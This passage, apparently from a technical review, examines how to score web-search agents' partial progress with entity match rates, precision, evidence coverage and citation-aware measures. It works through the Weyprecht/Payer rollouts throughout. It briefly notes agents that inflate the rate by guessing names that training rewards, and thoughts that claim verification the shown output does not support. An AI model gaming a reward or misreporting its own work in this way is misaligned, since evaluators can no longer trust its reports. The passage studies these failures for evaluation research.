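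The simplest remedy is to use the raw rate and give both agents the same questions. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* with evidence coverage, a rate of the same form that counts the parts of a question for which the agent retrieved the required passages. They trained one agent only on its answers and another with added credit for useful searches, then tested both on the same 1,200 questions. Mean coverage was 27.5% for the first agent and 32.0% for the second. The second agent had no coverage on 551 questions, compared with 616 for the first, and complete coverage on 167, compared with 142.

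Each agent attempted each question once. Normalising a group of one turns every score above zero into 1, so the two normalised averages would have been 48.7% and 54.1%. The second agent would still have scored higher, but only because it had fewer zeros. The extra questions with complete coverage would have made no difference.

Zhang and colleagues also use unnormalised figures when they compare agents, although they normalise in training. They tested their 30-billion-parameter agents on a set of BrowseComp questions that all of them could solve. The questions had an average of 10.1 statements to satisfy. The agent satisfied 4.5 before reinforcement learning, 4.0 after training on right-or-wrong rewards alone and 5.2 after training with their own reward. From these counts and the total, a reader can see both that the agents differ and that all of them leave about half the statements unsatisfied.

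Raw rates from many questions can be combined in two ways. One can calculate the rate for each question and average the results, or pool the entities, dividing all the matches by all the list entries:

$$\text{per question: } \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\frac{k_q}{m_q} \qquad\qquad \text{pooled: } \frac{\sum_q k_q}{\sum_q m_q}.$$

Here $Q$ is the number of questions, and $k_q$ is the number of entities named on question $q$, averaged over its rollouts if there are several. If an agent names both entities on a list of two and two on a list of ten, the average of the per-question rates is 0.6 and the pooled rate is 0.33.

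Pooling gives long lists more weight. In the data that Wu and colleagues built, paths of each length from three to seven hops make up about a fifth of the total, and the list has one entity per hop. In a pooled rate, questions with seven entities would therefore carry 28% of the weight and those with three only 12%. Long lists may belong to harder questions, but they can also come from a program that splits clues finely, so the average per question is the better default. The pooled rate is a useful second figure when many lists have only two or three entries, because a single match then changes a question's rate by 50 or 33 percentage points.

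The same issue arises with averages over several datasets. Huang and colleagues weight every question equally across seven benchmarks, six with 512 questions and one with 125. If they had averaged the seven benchmark scores instead, each question in the 125-question benchmark would have counted about four times as much as a question in any of the others.

Raw rates are also flawed, because stray and optional entries lower them. On the expedition question, an agent that does everything right up to the last step gets 0.75. A fixed reference maximum would correct this. Before the comparison, the evaluator runs a set of reference agents on each question and records the highest number of entities named in any of their rollouts. That number, probably three for the expedition question, is the divisor for every agent tested later. Unlike a group maximum, it stays the same when someone samples more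 rollouts or adds another agent.

However, the reference agents have to be strong. If none of them names more than one entity on a list of ten, the divisor is 1 and the problem with question B returns. If a later agent names more entities than the best reference agent, its rate should be allowed to exceed 1, because capping it would hide the improvement. Where the lists are clean, the raw rate is easier to explain and needs no reference runs.

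Neither kind of average shows how often agents that find the entities answer correctly. *AgentHop* (2026), a benchmark of questions about linked scientific papers, separately reports accuracy on the questions where the agent read at least one section of every paper that holds part of the answer. For entity lists, the equivalent would be accuracy among rollouts that named every listed entity. Since few rollouts will name all ten, the calculation could instead include all rollouts above a threshold chosen in advance.

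### Names that are not on the list

Both the raw and normalised rates measure only recall. Naming irrelevant entities does not lower the score, so an agent that lists a hundred candidates gets a perfect score if they include all ten reference entities.

The usual counterpart is precision, here the share of the names in the agent's thoughts that are on the list. If the agent writes $n$ distinct names and $k$ of them match, precision is $k/n$, and the F1 score that combines it with the match rate is

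$$F_1 = \frac{2k}{n + m}.$$

With ten listed entities, an agent that names eight of them and four others has an F1 score of 0.73. The agent that names a hundred scores 0.18, although its match rate is higher. *ImagineAgent* (2026) uses an F1 reward for another task, training a model to identify what people in a picture are doing and with which objects, so wrong guesses lower the reward.

In web search, though, many names missing from the list belong in a good rollout. In the successful Weyprecht rollout, the agent's thoughts contain all three listed entities, but also Weyprecht himself, the Austro-Hungarian North Pole expedition, Admiral Wilhelm von Tegetthoff and the Royal Geographical Society. Counting these four as errors gives a precision of 3/7 and an F1 of 0.6 for a search that went almost exactly as it should. An agent may also have to name a wrong candidate, such as Julius von Payer,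 to rule him out. In the step-by-step scoring by Lu and colleagues, correctly ruling out a wrong candidate adds 0.4 to a step's base score of 1.0, and exploring one is not penalised.

A narrower penalty would count only names known to be off the true path. The data from Wu and colleagues would allow this, because their program records one to three distractor branches for each question. These branches leave the true path at an intermediate entity, and their reward does not use them. One could report each agent's match rate along with the number of distractor names it mentions, though that number would include distractors the agent rejected.

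Most question sets have no such record, so the practical choice is to report the number of distinct names per rollout as a separate figure. Counting them requires a program that recognises names in general, since a search for listed strings misses any name that isn't on the list. If one agent has a match rate of 0.6 with 15 names per rollout and another has 0.7 with 60, the second may have matched more entities by guessing, and someone should read a sample of its thoughts before calling it the better searcher.

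## How well the rate tracks correct answers

If the entity match rate reflects how well an agent reasoned, it should usually be higher when the agent answers correctly. Zhao and colleagues tested this with WebSailor-7B, a seven-billion-parameter agent, which made eight attempts, or rollouts, at each question in a sample from SailorFog-QA. For each question, they averaged the number of matched entities separately over the correct and failed rollouts and noted which average was higher. For example, if three correct rollouts name 3, 2 and 3 of the listed entities and five failed ones name 2, 0, 1, 1 and 0, the correct rollouts have the higher average, 2.67 compared with 0.8.

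The correct rollouts had a higher average entity match rate than the failed ones on 1,939 of the 2,426 questions (about 80%), and a lower one on the other 487. Chance can't explain this split. If each question were a coin toss, the correct rollouts would lead on about 1,213 questions, and almost never on more than 1,300.

The count shows how often the correct rollouts had the higher average, but not by how much. A question with averages of 3 and 2.9 counts the same as one with averages of 3 and 0. The 80% also isn't the chance that a single correct rollout scores higher than a single failed one, because averaging over several rollouts smooths out random differences. Suppose a question has four correct and four failed rollouts, and the scores in both sets follow a bell curve with the same spread. If the correct average is higher 80% of the time, a single correct rollout scores higher than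 a single failed one only about 66% of the time.

The test also uses only questions with at least one correct and one failed rollout. The 1,939 questions therefore include none where all eight rollouts failed, which is when partial credit matters most. Li and colleagues built both the agent and the questions, so the split could be different with another agent or other questions.

Some of the 487 exceptions probably come from short lists and few rollouts, where one missed spelling can reverse the order. In others, the agent may not have needed all the entities. *CORE* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a version of BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark that pairs difficult questions with a fixed collection of documents and human judgements of which are relevant. The percentage of questions the agents answered correctly was much higher than the percentage of relevant documents they retrieved, so they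 often reached the right answer without all the listed evidence.

Zhao and colleagues also pooled the individual rollouts and plotted their normalised rates. The rates for correct rollouts peak sharply at 1. The rates for failed rollouts have a large peak at 0 and a noticeable spread across the middle and upper range, which the researchers interpret as near-misses.

This chart is weaker evidence than the count by question. Normalisation creates part of the peak at 1, and the peak at 0 includes entire groups in which no rollout named any reference entity. The chart also pools questions of different difficulty, so it partly compares easy questions, which supply most of the correct rollouts, with hard ones, which supply most of the failures.

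### Results for evidence coverage

Other researchers have run similar tests on evidence coverage. Coverage counts any required evidence the tools returned, whether or not the agent noticed it, so these results support the match rate only indirectly.

Luo and colleagues found a median coverage of 42% among correct rollouts and 26% among wrong ones. Correct rollouts had higher coverage from the start of the search, and the gap grew as the search went on. A judge model labeled which facts the retrieved text supported, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 91.0% of the 67 facts they checked. But the medians pool rollouts from all the questions. If some questions have both easily found evidence and easy answers, they will raise the median for correct rollouts even if coverage makes no difference within any one question.

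The same problem affects Huang and colleagues' curve for 1,200 questions, in which the average F1 score of the answers rose with coverage for both agents. Each agent attempted each question only once, so every point on the curve represents a different set of questions, as the researchers acknowledge. Three hundred of the questions need only one hop, and their coverage can only be zero or one, so simple questions are probably overrepresented among those with complete coverage.

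*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing six agents on the same 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions. On 366 of them, some agents retrieved a "gold" document, one with enough information to derive the answer, and others did not. On those 366 questions, the agents that retrieved a gold document answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the agents that didn't.

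That difference is much larger than the others, partly because an agent that finds a gold document is close to finding the answer, whereas an agent can name several intermediate entities and still be far from it. The comparison is also between different models, and a stronger model may be better at both searching and using what it finds.

The relation is weaker when agents can guess the answer. In *InterLV-Search*, Hou, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that require finding an entity and then a detail in its picture, such as a colour. The three strongest models were right 57% to 74% of the time when their last search returned the intended entity, and 23% to 34% of the time when it didn't. The same models answered 27% to 41% of the questions correctly without any tools, so their correct answers without the entity may not have come from a successful search. Entity lists have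 the same limitation, because an agent that names nothing on the list can still guess a colour or a country correctly, though rarely an obscure explorer.

### Other explanations for the difference

Correct rollouts might name more entities for reasons unrelated to better reasoning, such as differences between questions. Comparing the eight rollouts of the same question removes those differences, because they share the same difficulty, entity list and awkward spellings. Easier questions therefore can't explain the split of 1,939 to 487, though they may explain part of Luo's medians, Huang's curve and Zhao's own chart of pooled rollouts.

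Comparing rollouts of the same question does not control for length, and a longer rollout gives the agent more chances to name a listed entity. Among the agents that Liu and colleagues compared, wrong rollouts had 1.9 to 2.9 times as many searches on average as correct ones. Where agents disagreed on the same question, the correct ones made 14 fewer searches on average. WebSailor-7B's failed rollouts named fewer listed entities than its correct ones. If they were also longer, they had more chances to name entities, so length would make the rate look less closely related to correctness than it is.

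Closing summaries work in the opposite direction, because they can raise the match rate of correct rollouts after the search is over. Before answering, an agent often writes a last thought that goes through every clue in the question, and it may name an entity there for the first time. An agent with the wrong answer will tend to fill in some wrong names, and one that runs out of tokens writes no summary. This difference also arises between rollouts of the same question. In the Weyprecht example, the successful agent's summary contains all three listed entities, but it added nothing to the score because the agent had already named them.

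Agents also look up entities after they have guessed the answer. By its third thought, the successful agent was checking whether Weyprecht had received a British honour. It had written only one of the listed names, "Tegetthoff". It first wrote "International Polar Year" and the exact name of the medal in its fourth thought, after searching for Weyprecht by name. Its match rate was 1/3 when it picked its candidate and rose to 1 soon afterwards. The last two matches came from checking the right candidate, which is good practice, but they did not help the agent find him.

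An experiment in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gives some idea of how much a good guess helps. Two agents attempted 100 questions with no hint, with a wrong hint and with a correct hint. The table gives their accuracy and the average share of gold-marked pages they retrieved.

| Agent | Hint | Gold pages retrieved | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | None | 50.4% | 29% |
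| Qwen3.5 | Wrong | 51.4% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5 | Correct | 57.9% | 46% |
| Nemotron | None | 24.6% | 13% |
| Nemotron | Wrong | 31.4% | 19% |
| Nemotron | Correct | 35.2% | 34% |

With a correct hint, the two agents found 7.5 and 10.6 percentage points more of the gold pages than with no hint. Nemotron also found more with a wrong hint, so it found only 3.8 points more with a correct hint than with a wrong one. These differences are modest and come from 100 questions, but they fit the idea that an agent with the right candidate in mind then finds more of the gold pages.

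In the same experiment, the researchers also raised the number of results per search from five to twenty while keeping the wrong hint in place. The share of gold pages the agents retrieved rose by 8.6 percentage points, but their accuracy rose by only 0.5 points (95% confidence interval −5 to +6). Both results concern retrieved pages, and nobody has reported the same experiment with names in an agent's thoughts.

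Finally, some of the SailorFog-QA entity lists may include the answer itself. If many do, part of the 80% arises only because a correct answer counts as a match, and comparing rollouts of the same question doesn't correct for this.

### From predicting correctness to ranking failures

All these results compare right answers with wrong ones. In training, however, Zhao and colleagues use the rate only to give partial credit to wrong answers, which ranks them against one another. A correlation with correctness can't show whether that ranking is right, because all the answers being ranked are equally incorrect.

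A score can track correct answers well without distinguishing near-misses from other failures. For example, a much cruder score than the entity match rate could give a rollout 1 if its last thought contains the reference answer and 0 otherwise. It would separate correct rollouts from failed ones almost perfectly, but it would be useless for finding near-misses because nearly every failure would get a 0.

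The match rate at least varies among failures, and it is reasonable to put some trust in that variation. If agents succeed more often when they find more of the entities, finding them probably helps, so an agent that found most of them and failed was probably closer to the answer than one that found none. This argument is most convincing for chains like the *Revenant* question, where an agent that has identified *Titanic* needs only its director, and less so for a list of separate clues, where an agent can match several names while pursuing the wrong person.

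Even if the argument is right, the rate should track the quality of reasoning less reliably among failures than among all rollouts. Suppose the rate depends equally on how well the agent reasons and how many names it happens to write, and that these two factors are unrelated and each follow a bell curve. Suppose also that the better-reasoned half of the rollouts succeed and the rest fail. The correlation between the rate and the quality of reasoning is then 0.71 over all rollouts but 0.52 among the failures, because excluding the successes narrows the range of reasoning quality while the number of names varies as much as before.

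Length is also a more serious problem when comparing two wrong answers, because the agent that kept going longer and tried more names can score higher. When comparing right answers with wrong ones, length probably works against the rate.

To settle the matter, people would have to grade the reasoning in failed rollouts and compare the grades with the match rates. No published study appears to have done this. Zhao and colleagues read individual failures but don't report grades.

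The closest data come from *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which collected 1,243 failed rollouts from eight agents. Annotators marked the decisive mistake in each and assigned it one of six causes. In 25.0% of the failures, the correct answer appeared word for word in the text the agent retrieved. The figure was 35.6% when the agent mishandled its candidates, for instance by settling on one too early, and 12.4% when it never searched for some key evidence. A plain string search of a failed rollout can therefore help show what went wrong, at least to some extent.

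That is not enough to validate the match rate. Liang and colleagues searched for the final answer in the tools' output, while the match rate looks for intermediate entities in the agent's thoughts. Their labels also record the type of mistake, not how good the reasoning was. An agent that dismissed the right candidate did not necessarily reason better than one that missed a search. Only one annotator labelled each rollout, so there is no measure of how often two people would agree, and the annotators started from possible errors that a language model had proposed.

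*Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) includes human labels of reasoning. An annotator judged whether the search was useful and the reasoning correct in 97 search rounds, and a judge model agreed on 93 of them. All the rounds came from rollouts with correct answers, so the labels can't show whether any score ranks failures properly.

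Correct answers are an imperfect substitute for such grades. In *SRR-Judge* (2026), several language models rated the individual search and reasoning steps in 3,736 rollouts, and no model's ratings had a correlation above 0.5 with whether the final answer was correct. According to the paper, this is because correctness also depends on what the tools return and on chance in how the agent explores. Judging errors could also lower the correlation. But if the paper's explanation is even partly right, some well-reasoned rollouts fail and some badly reasoned ones succeed, so a score could predict correct answers well and still rank the reasoning in failed rollouts incorrectly.

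## Reading a high or low rate in a wrong answer

A failed rollout with a match rate of 2/3 may have needed only one more fact, or it may have gone wrong early and picked up names along the way. The agent that answered "Julius von Payer" to the question about the polar explorer Karl Weyprecht got this score. Zhao and colleagues print its thoughts, which show how it reached that score.

### The explorer question, thought by thought

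The list has three names: the ship *Tegetthoff*, the International Polar Year and the Founder's Medal. The table gives each agent's match rate after each thought, along with any of these names the agent had just added.

| After thought | Agent that answered Payer | Agent that answered Weyprecht |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 (Tegetthoff) |
| 3 | 1/3 (Tegetthoff) | 1/3 |
| 4 | 2/3 (the medal) | 1 (the Polar Year and the medal) |
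| 5 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 6 | 2/3 | (already answered) |

Both agents found the expedition with their first search and opened the same Wikipedia article, which names Payer and Weyprecht as the expedition's leaders. After that, they only had to choose between the two men.

Neither the ship nor the medal helps to choose between Weyprecht and Payer. Both men led the expedition, and according to the two rollouts, both received medals from the Royal Geographical Society, Weyprecht the Founder's and Payer the Patron's. The question specifies only "one of the highest honors" of a British geographical society, so either medal fits. Only the proposal for the International Polar Year separates the two men, and the failed agent never named it in its thoughts. Its 2/3 comes entirely from clues that fit the wrong man about as well as the right one. An agent that named only the Polar Year would have scored 1/3,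 but a search for the person who proposed it would probably have led directly to Weyprecht.

By its third thought, the failed agent had settled on Payer as a leader of the expedition and was looking for the honour he had received. It opened his Wikipedia page and then a list of the society's medallists, which listed him under 1875. It had also queried the Wikipedia page about his role in international polar science, but in its last two thoughts it considered only the medal. Payer was close to the right answer in that only two candidates were left, but the reasoning was less close because the agent tested him on a clue that could not distinguish between the two.

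The score of 2/3 also doesn't mean the agent was two thirds of the way to the answer, because the three entities are separate clues, not successive steps like those in the *Revenant* question.

A match also doesn't mean that the agent had confirmed anything. Both agents first wrote the medal's listed name as something they still had to look up.

Zhao and colleagues shorten the tools' output to a few lines and omit the extract from Payer's page. The failed agent may therefore have overlooked a text that credited Weyprecht with the Polar Year, or it may never have received one. The match rate would be 2/3 in both cases.

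### Wrong answers with a high rate

The most favourable explanation for a high rate is that only the last step went wrong. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (Diehl and Lim, 2026) gives an example from 2WikiMultiHopQA, which asks for the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham. One paragraph identifies his mother as Eleanor de Bohun, and another identifies Mary de Bohun as Eleanor's sister, so the answer is Mary. The researchers tested an agent using Reflexion, a method in which the agent writes notes on a failed attempt and tries again. It read both facts in all five attempts but answered "Eleanor de Bohun" each time. If Eleanor were the only reference entity, each attempt would have a match rate of 1, which would fairly describe a search that found everything it needed.

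An agent can also have all the right names and attach a fact to the wrong one, as Lee and Lim (2026) show in *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation*. They illustrate the problem with a question about the year in which Daniel Day-Lewis won the Best Actor Oscar for *My Left Foot*. A search tool that returns single sentences might supply these four facts:

- "He" won the award at a ceremony in 1990.
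- "He" won the award at a ceremony in 1994.
- Day-Lewis starred in *My Left Foot*.
- Tom Hanks starred in *Philadelphia*.

These sentences don't connect either year with either actor, so a model that picks one is guessing. It could name the same people and films in its thoughts whether it guesses 1990, which is correct, or 1994, which is wrong, so the match rate would not distinguish the two cases.

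To measure the effect, Lee and Lim gave a model the same retrieved sentences in two versions, one of which began each sentence with the name of the person or thing its source passage was about. Adding the name raised the share of exactly correct answers by 9.2 percentage points on MuSiQue, 9.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 5.2 on HotpotQA. Some of the original failures therefore occurred because the sentences did not make clear whom or what they described.

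An agent can also raise the rate by guessing. It may do this without trying to raise its score, as the failed agent did when it mentioned two medals, or because training has rewarded it for naming more entities.

Names can also come from the model's memory. Jenkins, Korlakai Vinayak and Hu (2026), in *GRASP*, asked Gemini 3 Flash multi-hop questions without letting it search. Its answers matched the reference exactly for 17.8% of questions from MuSiQue, 39.6% from 2WikiMultiHopQA and 39.5% from HotpotQA. A model that already knows the answer probably knows many of the entities leading to it and can name them before searching. A correct name from memory still helps the agent, but it isn't evidence of good searching. The successful agent in the explorer example may have remembered the medal, since it wrote "Founder's Medal" before any of the printed tool output mentioned one.

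Finally, the grader may mark a correct answer wrong. Jenkins and colleagues inspected 50 answers to MuSiQue questions that had been scored as errors and attributed six to the dataset. In those six, the question was about one entity, but the reference answer was about another with the same name, such as Atlanta in Georgia and Atlanta in Michigan, or Francis Bacon the painter and Francis Bacon the philosopher. The agent correctly distinguished the two and was marked wrong. A string search for "Francis Bacon" would repeat the dataset's mistake because it matches both men.

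### How often agents fail with the evidence in hand

These failures would matter little if agents usually got the answer right once they had the evidence. Two studies counted how many wrong answers came after a system had retrieved all the evidence the dataset marks as necessary. In *PRISM*, Nahid and Rafiei (2025) used language models to select the relevant passages from the ten or twenty supplied with each question, and another model call to answer from the selection. Diehl and Lim had an agent choose which of the supplied paragraphs to read, one at a time. The table gives the share of wrong answers that came despite complete evidence, with Diehl and Lim's two models combined.

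| Dataset | Nahid and Rafiei | Diehl and Lim |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 37.1% | 55.0% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 32.7% | 85.3% |
| MuSiQue | 53.6% | 34.8% |

The dataset with the most such failures differs between the two columns, so the share depends on the system as well as on the questions. Diehl and Lim's agent rarely missed a necessary paragraph on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so missing evidence could explain few of its wrong answers there. On MuSiQue, it missed at least one necessary paragraph for more than a third of the questions.

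Both studies probably overstate the problem, because they count an answer as wrong unless it matches the reference exactly after minor clean-up. They can therefore count a correct answer in different words as a failure despite complete evidence. They also record what the system retrieved, but an agent can read a paragraph without naming its entities in a thought. The figures show that complete evidence and a wrong answer often occur together, but not how often the match rate is high when they do.

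Jenkins and colleagues examined the reasoning behind 50 wrong answers from their system, GRASP, which plans a series of sub-questions and gives each one to a separate sub-agent. They attribute six of the wrong answers to dataset errors, eight to retrieval and 36 to reasoning. In 13 of the 36, the system planned the wrong sub-questions, so it may never have searched for the necessary facts. In the other 23, about half of the 44 errors not caused by the dataset, the sub-agent had sufficient evidence but drew the wrong conclusion.

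The researchers describe four recurring mistakes among these 23. Some sub-agents picked the most prominent of several candidates, and some answered at the wrong level of detail. Others let remembered knowledge override the text they were reading, and others misread the sub-question and extracted a neighbouring fact. An agent could make any of these mistakes after naming every entity on the list.

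### Answering again from the same evidence

If an agent has the evidence and only its conclusion is wrong, rereading the same evidence might be enough to correct it. Diehl and Lim built their method on this idea. While the agent searches, it keeps lists of what it still needs to know and what it has concluded, and the program saves the text of every paragraph the agent reads. When the search ends, the program calls the same model again with only the question and the saved text, so the agent's earlier conclusions and proposed answer can't mislead the model.

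In a demonstration run on the Humphrey question, the agent proposed a wrong answer even though it had read both facts about the de Bohun sisters. The new call then gave the correct answer, Mary de Bohun.

The most direct test used 1,000 HotpotQA questions and a search engine covering 5.2 million introductory paragraphs from Wikipedia. Diehl and Lim compared the answer the agent submitted at the end of its search with the answer from the new call. The word-overlap F1 score rose for both models.

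| | GPT-4.1 Mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts compared | 909 | 409 |
| F1 of the agent's own answer | 43.6 | 55.0 |
| F1 of the new answer | 64.8 | 61.9 |
| Answers that became exactly correct | 254 | 55 |
| Answers that stopped being exactly correct | 33 | 20 |

For GPT-4.1 Mini, the new call turned 28% of all compared answers from inexact to exact without further searching. The researchers acknowledge that some of the gain may come from better wording, because both scores penalise correct answers that contain extra words. The comparison also excludes rollouts in which the agent never submitted a valid answer, which removes more than half of the Haiku 4.5 runs.

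Re-answering does not repair every failure. In the main experiment, where the paragraphs came with the questions, 1,510 of the 6,000 answers from the new call were still inexact even though the agent had read all the necessary evidence. Another 1,248 were inexact, and the agent lacked at least one necessary paragraph. When Diehl and Lim added the missing paragraphs for these and repeated the call, 26.8% of the answers became exactly correct, compared with 1.4% when they repeated it unchanged. The missing evidence clearly mattered, but nearly three quarters of these answers stayed inexact even after it was added.

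The same procedure can help interpret a high match rate in a single rollout. An evaluator gives a model the question and the text the tools returned, without the agent's thoughts, and asks for an answer. If the new answer is correct, the search probably succeeded and the agent drew the wrong conclusion. If it is wrong again, the text may lack a necessary fact, or the model may be unable to combine the facts. In the explorer example, the result would depend on whether any page the agent opened credited Weyprecht with the Polar Year.

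Diehl and Lim did not calculate match rates. If re-answering repaired more high-rate failures than low-rate ones, that would be good evidence that a high rate identifies near-misses.

### Sound reasoning with a low rate

An agent that reasons well can still have a lower rate if it uses other forms of a name, gives names only in tool calls, or writes very short thoughts. In GRASP, a system with several agents, each sub-agent passes on only its answer and discards its working, so a scorer that reads only the last step will miss names that appeared earlier.

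An agent can also answer correctly without some of the listed entities. When Nahid and Rafiei's system had retrieved only part of the necessary evidence, it still answered 42.6% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, 24.5% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 15.2% on MuSiQue. They attribute this to redundant evidence, though the model may also have remembered some of the answers. Either way, missing evidence is weak grounds, at least on HotpotQA, for concluding that an agent was far from the answer.

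The position of a mistake also has a large effect on the match rate. Suppose a question has three intermediate entities, each of which leads to the next. An agent that misreads a sentence at the first step may name none of them, while one that misreads a sentence at the last step has already named all three. Their match rates would then be 0 and 1, though the mistakes may be equally bad. Among the 23 faulty conclusions that Jenkins and colleagues found, four occurred at the first sub-question, ten at the second, eight at the third and one at the fourth. GRASP cannot revise an earlier sub-answer, so every later sub-agent inherits the mistake.

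For chains like this, the rate is better evidence of how far an agent got than of how well it reasoned. A trainer may still want to know how far the agent got, since one that fails at the last step has less left to learn about that question. The rate is less useful for deciding which of two agents makes fewer mistakes.

### Three failures the rate does not identify

Zhao and colleagues describe three kinds of failure that they saw repeatedly in their agents, in addition to factual errors.

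In the first, which they call broken reasoning coherence, the agent stops pursuing the goal it has just set. One agent opened a page about the Teatro Farnese, a theatre in Parma, to find its notable architectural features. The page described a relevant feature, a single frame through which the audience views the action. The agent ignored this in its next thought and began to consider whether another theatre, the Teatro alla Scala, was relevant. If the Teatro Farnese was on the list and the agent had already named it, the lapse would not have lowered its match rate.

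In distracted querying, the agent drifts away from the question and eventually runs out of space. One question asked for the year in which a performer first played a multi-screen instrument. The agent searched for the instrument and the performer Charlotte Moorman, then turned to the Museum of Modern Art and stopped including anything about dates in its search. It may have named the important entities by then, and entity match rate, which only checks for names, would not show that it had lost track of the question.

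The third failure is information overload. An agent looking for someone appointed to the board of a central banking system sent three almost identical queries at once. Only one contained the important word, "Chair", and the agent missed the useful result among all the returned text. Its match rate would be as low as if the search had never returned the right name.

An evaluator can distinguish some of these cases by checking separately whether each listed entity's name appears in the tools' output and whether it appears in the thoughts.

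| In the tools' output | In the thoughts | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agent noticed the name, though it may have misused it |
| Yes | No | The agent overlooked it, didn't need it or called it something else |
| No | Yes | The agent guessed it or remembered it |
| No | No | The search never reached it, or the agent took another route |

The order also matters. If a name appears in a thought before it appears in any output, the agent guessed or remembered it and may have confirmed it later.

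Before this comparison, the program should remove any passages in the tool output that repeat the agent's own words. In the rollouts that Zhao and colleagues print, the search tool repeats the agent's query at the top of its results, and the visit tool repeats the agent's stated goal. Searching the tool output of the failed explorer rollout for "Polar Year" would therefore find the agent's own words. If these passages are left in, names that the agent guessed will look like names that it found.

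### Whether the thoughts explain the answer

All these interpretations assume that the agent's thoughts are related to how it reached its answer. But thoughts are text the model generates, and they may not accurately describe what led to that answer.

The failed explorer rollout gives some reason for doubt. In its last thought, the agent says it compared the two leaders and chose Payer because he was the one who had received the society's honour. But it was already treating Payer as its candidate in the third thought, before it had looked at any medal, and its later page visits were all about him. The medal seems more like a justification for the choice than the reason for it. The successful agent also says at the end that it verified Weyprecht's medal through multiple sources, although the shortened output doesn't show any of them.

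A narrower question is whether the retrieved text supports what the agent writes. In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) had three experts label 190 rollouts with more than 1,800 steps, including whether the evidence supported the factual content of each reasoning step. The experts' agreement on the labels was 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Language models that applied the same labels agreed with the experts at 0.69 to 0.75, which the researchers considered good enough to use such judges on 28,493 rollouts. They found that agents trained with reinforcement learning were good at gathering evidence but weaker at reasoning from it.

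A check of this kind would catch the claim that Payer had a key role in founding international polar science, if nothing the agent read supported it. The match rate would miss the claim because it contains no listed name. But even a well-supported thought may not have contributed to the answer. The agent may have remembered the answer and then written down the evidence for it, in which case its thoughts would contain all the right names and its match rate would be 1.

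To test whether the answer depends on naming a listed entity, a researcher could remove the entity from the thought where it first appears, or replace it with a wrong one, and let the agent continue from there. If the agent gives the same answer without looking the entity up again, the name in that thought probably wasn't necessary. The test would need many rollouts, because an agent can take a different route by chance even when nothing has been changed.

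## Measures that also score evidence, links and steps

An agent that names both DiCaprio and *Titanic* gets an entity match rate of 1, even if it has read nothing that connects them. Several other measures require more than the name, such as a supporting page or a link to the next fact.

*STAMP* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorted rollouts by the strongest evidence the agent had reached. Agents that had confirmed nothing relevant answered 18.0% of questions correctly, compared with 30.8% for agents that had confirmed a hidden entity but no relation, and 69.1% for those that had confirmed at least one relation between two entities. Part of the last gap arises because 40% of the training questions have a single hidden entity, which is the answer itself, so an agent that confirms a relation there has practically solved the question. Even so, a gap of 38 points is a good reason to check relations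 as well as names.

### Statements, citations and links to the answer

Zhang and colleagues' citation-aware score counts statements instead of names. The model that marks a question's hidden entities with placeholders also splits the question into single facts about them. The *Revenant* question would give three statements:

- E1 won the Best Actor Oscar for *The Revenant*.
- E2 is a 1997 film starring E1.
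- E0, the answer, directed E2.

The scorer then processes each rollout in three stages.

1. A judge model reads the final response and notes the name it gives for each placeholder. A statement goes forward only if the response names all its entities.
2. A program collects the text that the agent retrieved from the pages it cites, up to a limit of 20 pages. The judge decides whether this text fully supports each remaining statement, with the names filled in.
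3. The program builds a graph that links each supported statement to its entities, and searches outwards from the agent's answer. Only the statements it can reach count.

The score is the number of statements that pass all three stages divided by the number of statements in the question. The names need not match a reference list, so an agent that identifies the Oscar winner as Tom Hardy fails at the second stage.

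The third stage can reduce a near-miss to a score of 0. Suppose the agent that found DiCaprio and *Titanic* but answered "Steven Spielberg" had explained its answer and cited its pages. The first two statements would have support. But no page supports the claim that Spielberg directed *Titanic*, so nothing would connect the answer to the other two statements, and the score would be 0, even though the same rollout has an entity match rate of 1. An agent that correctly answers "James Cameron" and names *Titanic*, but never says who won the Oscar, scores 1/3. The score is therefore suited to ranking correct answers, which is how Zhang and colleagues use it, but is a poor way to find failures at the last step.

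Each check removes a substantial share of the statements. Before reinforcement learning, the agent on average named the entities for 8.0 of 10.1 statements on BrowseComp questions, cited pages that supported 6.2, and satisfied 4.5. So 44% of the statements that passed the naming check failed a later one, even though the agent could answer these questions.

The judge's errors can add up across the stages. In the ten rollouts that people checked, it correctly judged 95.1% of 164 statements and 97.7% of the hidden entities. If its mistakes were independent, it would correctly judge both a statement and its two hidden entities about 91% of the time. In a chain, wrongly rejecting a statement next to the answer also disconnects the rest of the chain from the answer.

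One published rollout shows how strict the judge has to be. The question describes a spy who blew his cover in Asia to a group of foreign officers. In its last thought, the agent notes that its source mentions only a former acquaintance, but decides to cite it anyway. A strict judge should reject the cited statement, but Zhang and colleagues present the rollout as one in which the agent confirmed every constraint.

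Even a supported statement may rest on a single source that several sites have copied. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 rollouts from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant, whose answers had all passed the service's own correctness check. In 33.2% of them, the agent cited several pages that traced back to the same source. The paper proposes a sequence of up to six checks, which cover whether the sources are independent and whether the answer deals properly with sources that disagree. A rollout's score is the number of the first check it fails, or 7 if it passes them all. If all the available evidence comes from one source, no honest answer can score above 3.

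The citation-aware score requires one model call per question to write the statements and two judge calls per rollout. The agent must cite pages as well as explain its answer.

### Missing links in a chain

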